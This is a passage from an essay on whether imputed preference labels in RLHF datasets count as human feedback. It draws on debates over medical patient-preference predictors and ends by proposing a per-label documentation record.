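With $p_0 = 0.5$, $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, two evenly matched answers appear to split 53 to 47. The score gap is only 0.12, but a policy trained with a penalty strength of 0.1 would write the comforting answer 3.3 times as often as the other. Hiring more people under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, and it adds less information than it seems to. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

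Imputation would copy such a shift to pairs that nobody judged, and an audit could miss it. If the people who judge the audit sample work under the same strain, their labels will agree with the imputed ones and the measured error will be small. Asking the same person again in the same week may not reveal it either. A developer would have to compare judgments from different teams, or from the start and end of a work shift. Preference datasets seldom allow this. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, they usually contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, often a timestamp and sometimes an annotator's identifier, but almost never the workload, the breaks or what the annotator had been reading.

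Some human labels are poor evidence of what people want, which weakens the assumption that an imputed label is always worse than a human one. But this doesn't make the imputed label any more human, since it inherits any flaws in the judgments it is based on.

### Estimates of feedback or output of a model

Many statisticians would treat imputed labels as estimates of human feedback, just as imputed incomes are estimates of incomes, and would judge them by whether the error is small and known.

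Imputation works well for statements about groups. A census office that imputes incomes can publish a good average without claiming to know what any one household earns. Similarly, a developer can use imputed labels to estimate how often people prefer longer answers, as long as an audit measures the error.

The comparison with surveys also limits what a developer may claim. In the audit example earlier, 10,000 imputed labels improved the estimate about as much as 230 more human labels would have. Describing the full dataset as 10,500 human preferences would therefore overstate the human evidence about fourteenfold. Unless the developer accepts bias, adding imputed labels cannot reduce the estimate's uncertainty below a floor set by the human sample. Where people have no settled view, imputation can only estimate how they would have answered on the day.

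Others hold that an imputed label is a model's output and that developers must record it separately from human judgments. Lowmanstone and colleagues' results support this view, because different imputation methods gave conflicting pictures of the same annotators. The label therefore depends on the method as well as on the people.

Rankings don't fit neatly into a strict division between human and model labels. When an annotator ranks nine answers, most of the recorded pairs follow by transitivity, but it would be odd to call them model output, since the annotator put all nine in order. By contrast, a reward model's label for an unfamiliar prompt may depend more on the model's earlier training than on any annotator. A single "synthetic" tag would treat the two alike, so the record should name the method that produced each label.

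If imputed labels are stored separately from human ones, researchers don't have to agree on whether they count as human feedback, because anyone who rejects them can drop them and everyone else can use the whole dataset. But storing them separately achieves little if the developer then mixes the two kinds for training, because the loss gives both the same weight.

### Predicting what patients would want

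A third view is that a preference counts as a person's feedback only if the person expressed it or authorised the prediction. Lequeu and colleagues, drawing on Revel and Pénigaud, describe predicting missing votes as a form of algorithmic representation. The software attributes preferences to people who never expressed them, which affects how decision-makers see those people. A human representative is usually accountable to somebody, but participants in a consultation can rarely see the votes predicted for them, let alone correct them.

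Medical ethicists have debated this question in more detail than anyone in AI. When patients can no longer make decisions, doctors commonly ask a relative to choose what the patient would have chosen, but relatives often get it wrong. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports on 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in hypothetical situations and relatives or other representatives tried to predict their answers. The predictions were right about 68 percent of the time, and representatives the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin.

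A rule that used no information about the individual predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 percent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. On a set of somewhat easier scenarios, the rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases and the patients' representatives in 78.4 percent.

Even when the rule and a relative are equally accurate, their errors can affect different patients. A relative can be wrong about anyone. The rule makes the same prediction for every patient in a given situation, so when it predicts what most people want, it is wrong about those who want something else. A reward model that gives each answer a single score has the same limitation.

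Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, examined whether a more refined version, the patient preference predictor, was feasible. It would use a large survey to find how treatment wishes vary with characteristics such as age and religion, and predict a patient's wishes from those of similar people. They saw several possible roles for it, from an aid to discussion to a default that doctors would follow unless they had a compelling reason not to. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first version built with machine learning, using data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. This predictor was up to 70.6 percent accurate, which is close to the accuracy of relatives.

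Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) went further in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposing to fine-tune a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. The two proposals differ much as a shared reward model differs from a personalised one.

The case for the personalised predictor sometimes relies on a misleading number. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models simulated 1,052 people on the basis of long interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues then suggest that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most relatives achieve. But if people repeat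 80 percent of their answers, the simulations' accuracy is 85 percent of 80 percent, or 68 percent, the same as the relatives' figure. Papers on imputed preferences could make the same mistake whenever they report accuracy relative to people's own consistency.

Most people who have been asked about patient preference predictors like the idea. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 26 surrogates, people who had made decisions for a patient. Of these, 21 supported using a predictor if it made predictions more accurate, and an earlier survey had found that most patients agreed. But the two groups disagreed about who should decide whether to use it. The surrogates thought they should, even against the patient's wishes. Some also feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care, or that it would be biased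 against minorities. The interview sample was small and recruited through clinicians, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

### Objections from autonomy

Critics of the predictor say that accuracy isn't enough to respect a patient's autonomy. They object, for example, that a decision made for a patient should rest on that patient's reasons, whereas the original predictor relies on what people of the same age and religion tend to want. Earp and colleagues reply that the personalised version draws on the patient's own words. They add that a relative who remembers what the patient wanted, but not why, would still be an acceptable source.

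Another objection is that people care how others work out their wishes. A patient might accept a prediction based on a questionnaire but resent one based on old social media posts. The reply is to make the predictor voluntary and let people exclude sources in advance. This is a large concession, since the prediction's legitimacy then depends partly on the patient's agreement. It also leaves open what to do for patients who never stated a choice. Earp and colleagues list several options, including asking a relative for consent and not using the predictor at all, but don't choose among them.

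The point that seems to me hardest to answer comes from Funer and Hempeler's *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026). They rank a patient's stated wishes above any prediction, however accurate, because stated wishes are usually better evidence and are also decisions. Following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, they say that written instructions for future care are "performative, not merely evidentiary", because a patient exercises a right to decide by writing them. Even a prediction that is excellent evidence of what someone would decide can't be that person's decision.

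This distinction sorts the cases in AI quite well. Voting in a public consultation is an act of taking part in a decision, so a predicted vote can inform the organisers but can't stand in for the participant, even if the prediction introduces no distortion. A hired annotator's comparison is mostly evidence about which answers people find better, and a sufficiently accurate estimate can serve the same purpose. The annotator may lose pay if a developer predicts the next judgment, but loses little else. Personalised assistants lie in between. An assistant that predicts which answer a user would like is using evidence, while an agent on Habermolt that ranks statements in the user's name is taking the user's place.

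Developers also have to decide what to predict. Some patients would refuse an injection only because they are terrified of needles. Earp and colleagues say that a predictor should aim at treatment in line with the patient's deeper values, even where the patient would have refused it. Applied to preference data, this would mean predicting which answer an annotator would endorse on reflection, for instance after noticing that the longer answer adds no information. That might be a better target for training, but hidden judgments can't test such a prediction because they record what people chose. A developer who overrides the likely choice needs judgments that people made after reflection.

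### Where the comparison with patients fails

The debate starts from a patient who can't be asked, whereas annotators usually can be. A developer who imputes a label has normally decided that asking would cost too much. That may be a good reason to impute, but it is different from being unable to ask, and it weakens as the stakes of the label rise. Some annotators really are out of reach, because they have left the company or the dataset doesn't identify them. Other people can then judge the pair, which gives it a human label but doesn't show what the missing annotator would have preferred.

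A developer can also check imputed labels by sending a random sample of them to the people they describe. Nobody can confirm what an unconscious patient wants, so researchers test predictors of patients' preferences on healthy people and hypothetical illnesses. Developers therefore have less excuse than hospitals for not checking.

Also, while a treatment decision mainly affects the patient, a preference label affects everyone who uses the model. An annotator's permission therefore determines only whether the developer may attribute the label to them, not whether the label is good enough to train on.

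A gap in the data can be a choice. Someone who skips a pair of answers because both are offensive, or who passes on a proposal in a consultation, has declined to take a side. Imputing a side anyway is more like overruling a patient than guessing the wishes of a patient who left no instructions.

Some commentators in the medical debate have suggested that a predictor could draft a patient's instructions while the patient can still approve or change them. The patient's approval would turn the prediction into a decision. A platform could likewise show people their predicted votes and ask them to confirm each one. People may accept whatever is already filled in, however. To measure this, the platform could ask some of them to vote without seeing the prediction and compare the results.

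### If every reward model imputes

The fourth position starts from the observation that all RLHF depends on imputation, because the policy learns from scores for answers that nobody has judged. If inferred preferences never count as human feedback, very little of what shapes a model through RLHF does. On this view, it makes more sense to ask whether the developer disclosed the inference, checked it and gave people a chance to object.

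A reward model's score normally serves one training run. A stored label marks one answer as "chosen" and another as "rejected", and other developers can copy it, count it, train new reward models on it or use it as a test. With each reuse, the label becomes easier to mistake for a person's judgment. If a reward model's own labels end up in its test set, its accuracy will look better than it is. These risks are a reason to require more documentation for stored labels than for temporary scores.

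The three conditions are also unequal. Disclosure takes little effort and makes the other two possible, but it doesn't show whether the imputed preferences are any good. Checking does, as far as the checkers are able to judge. The chance to object is the weakest in practice. Few Habermolt users revised their agents' opinions, and the rest may never have looked. Annotators typically never learn that a developer has imputed anything for them. Silence is therefore poor evidence of consent, so a right to object can supplement permission but can't replace it where permission is needed.

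I would therefore keep the term "human feedback" for judgments that people gave, including every pair in a ranking they made, and call the rest estimates. Estimates can serve much of the same purpose in training when an audit supports them. A developer needs permission to present an estimate as a particular person's view, and should not count it as a vote unless that person has confirmed it.

### What a record of an imputed label needs

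Existing documentation rules only partly cover imputed preferences. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, now a widely used form for describing datasets. Its questions cover whether people reported the data directly or someone inferred them from other data, whether anyone verified them, and what is missing and why. A developer who answers these questions fully would disclose imputation, but the answers describe the dataset as a whole and don't show which labels were imputed.

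In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary covers alignment as well as earlier training, and has a section where providers state whether they trained on data that AI generated for them and which models generated it. A reward model's labels seem to belong in that section. Labels from a short program that infers a preference for A over C from preferences for A over B and B over C may not, since the program is hardly an AI model. A provider could also fill in the section truthfully by naming a model that wrote practice questions, and readers would still not learn what share of the preference labels came from people.

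To be useful, a record has to be attached to each label. The table shows a possible record for Ema's missing judgment on pair 4 from the earlier matrix completion example. The audit result, date and permission are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person and pair | Ema, pair 4 |
| Status | Imputed |
| Reason for the gap | Ema never saw the pair |
| Label and probability | Second answer, 82 percent |
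| Method | Matrix completion with two factors, run of 3 March |
| Judgments used | Ema on pairs 1 and 2, Ana and Dev on pairs 1, 2 and 4 |
| Audit | 71 of 100 similar labels matched a new human judgment |
| Permission | Training only, not publication under Ema's name |

Recording the reason for the gap distinguishes a pair that Ema never saw from one she refused to judge. Recording the probability keeps a nearly even prediction from being treated as a firm preference, though in this example the audit suggests that 82 percent is too high. If Dev later withdraws from the dataset or turns out to have clicked at random, the developer can use the list of judgments to find and recompute every label that depended on Dev. For human labels, the record should include the time and the length of the session, because nobody can test for the effects of strain without them.

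In a large dataset, thousands of labels would share most of these entries, so a developer could store them once per batch. The original table, with its blanks, should stay available alongside the completed one so that others can fill the gaps differently.
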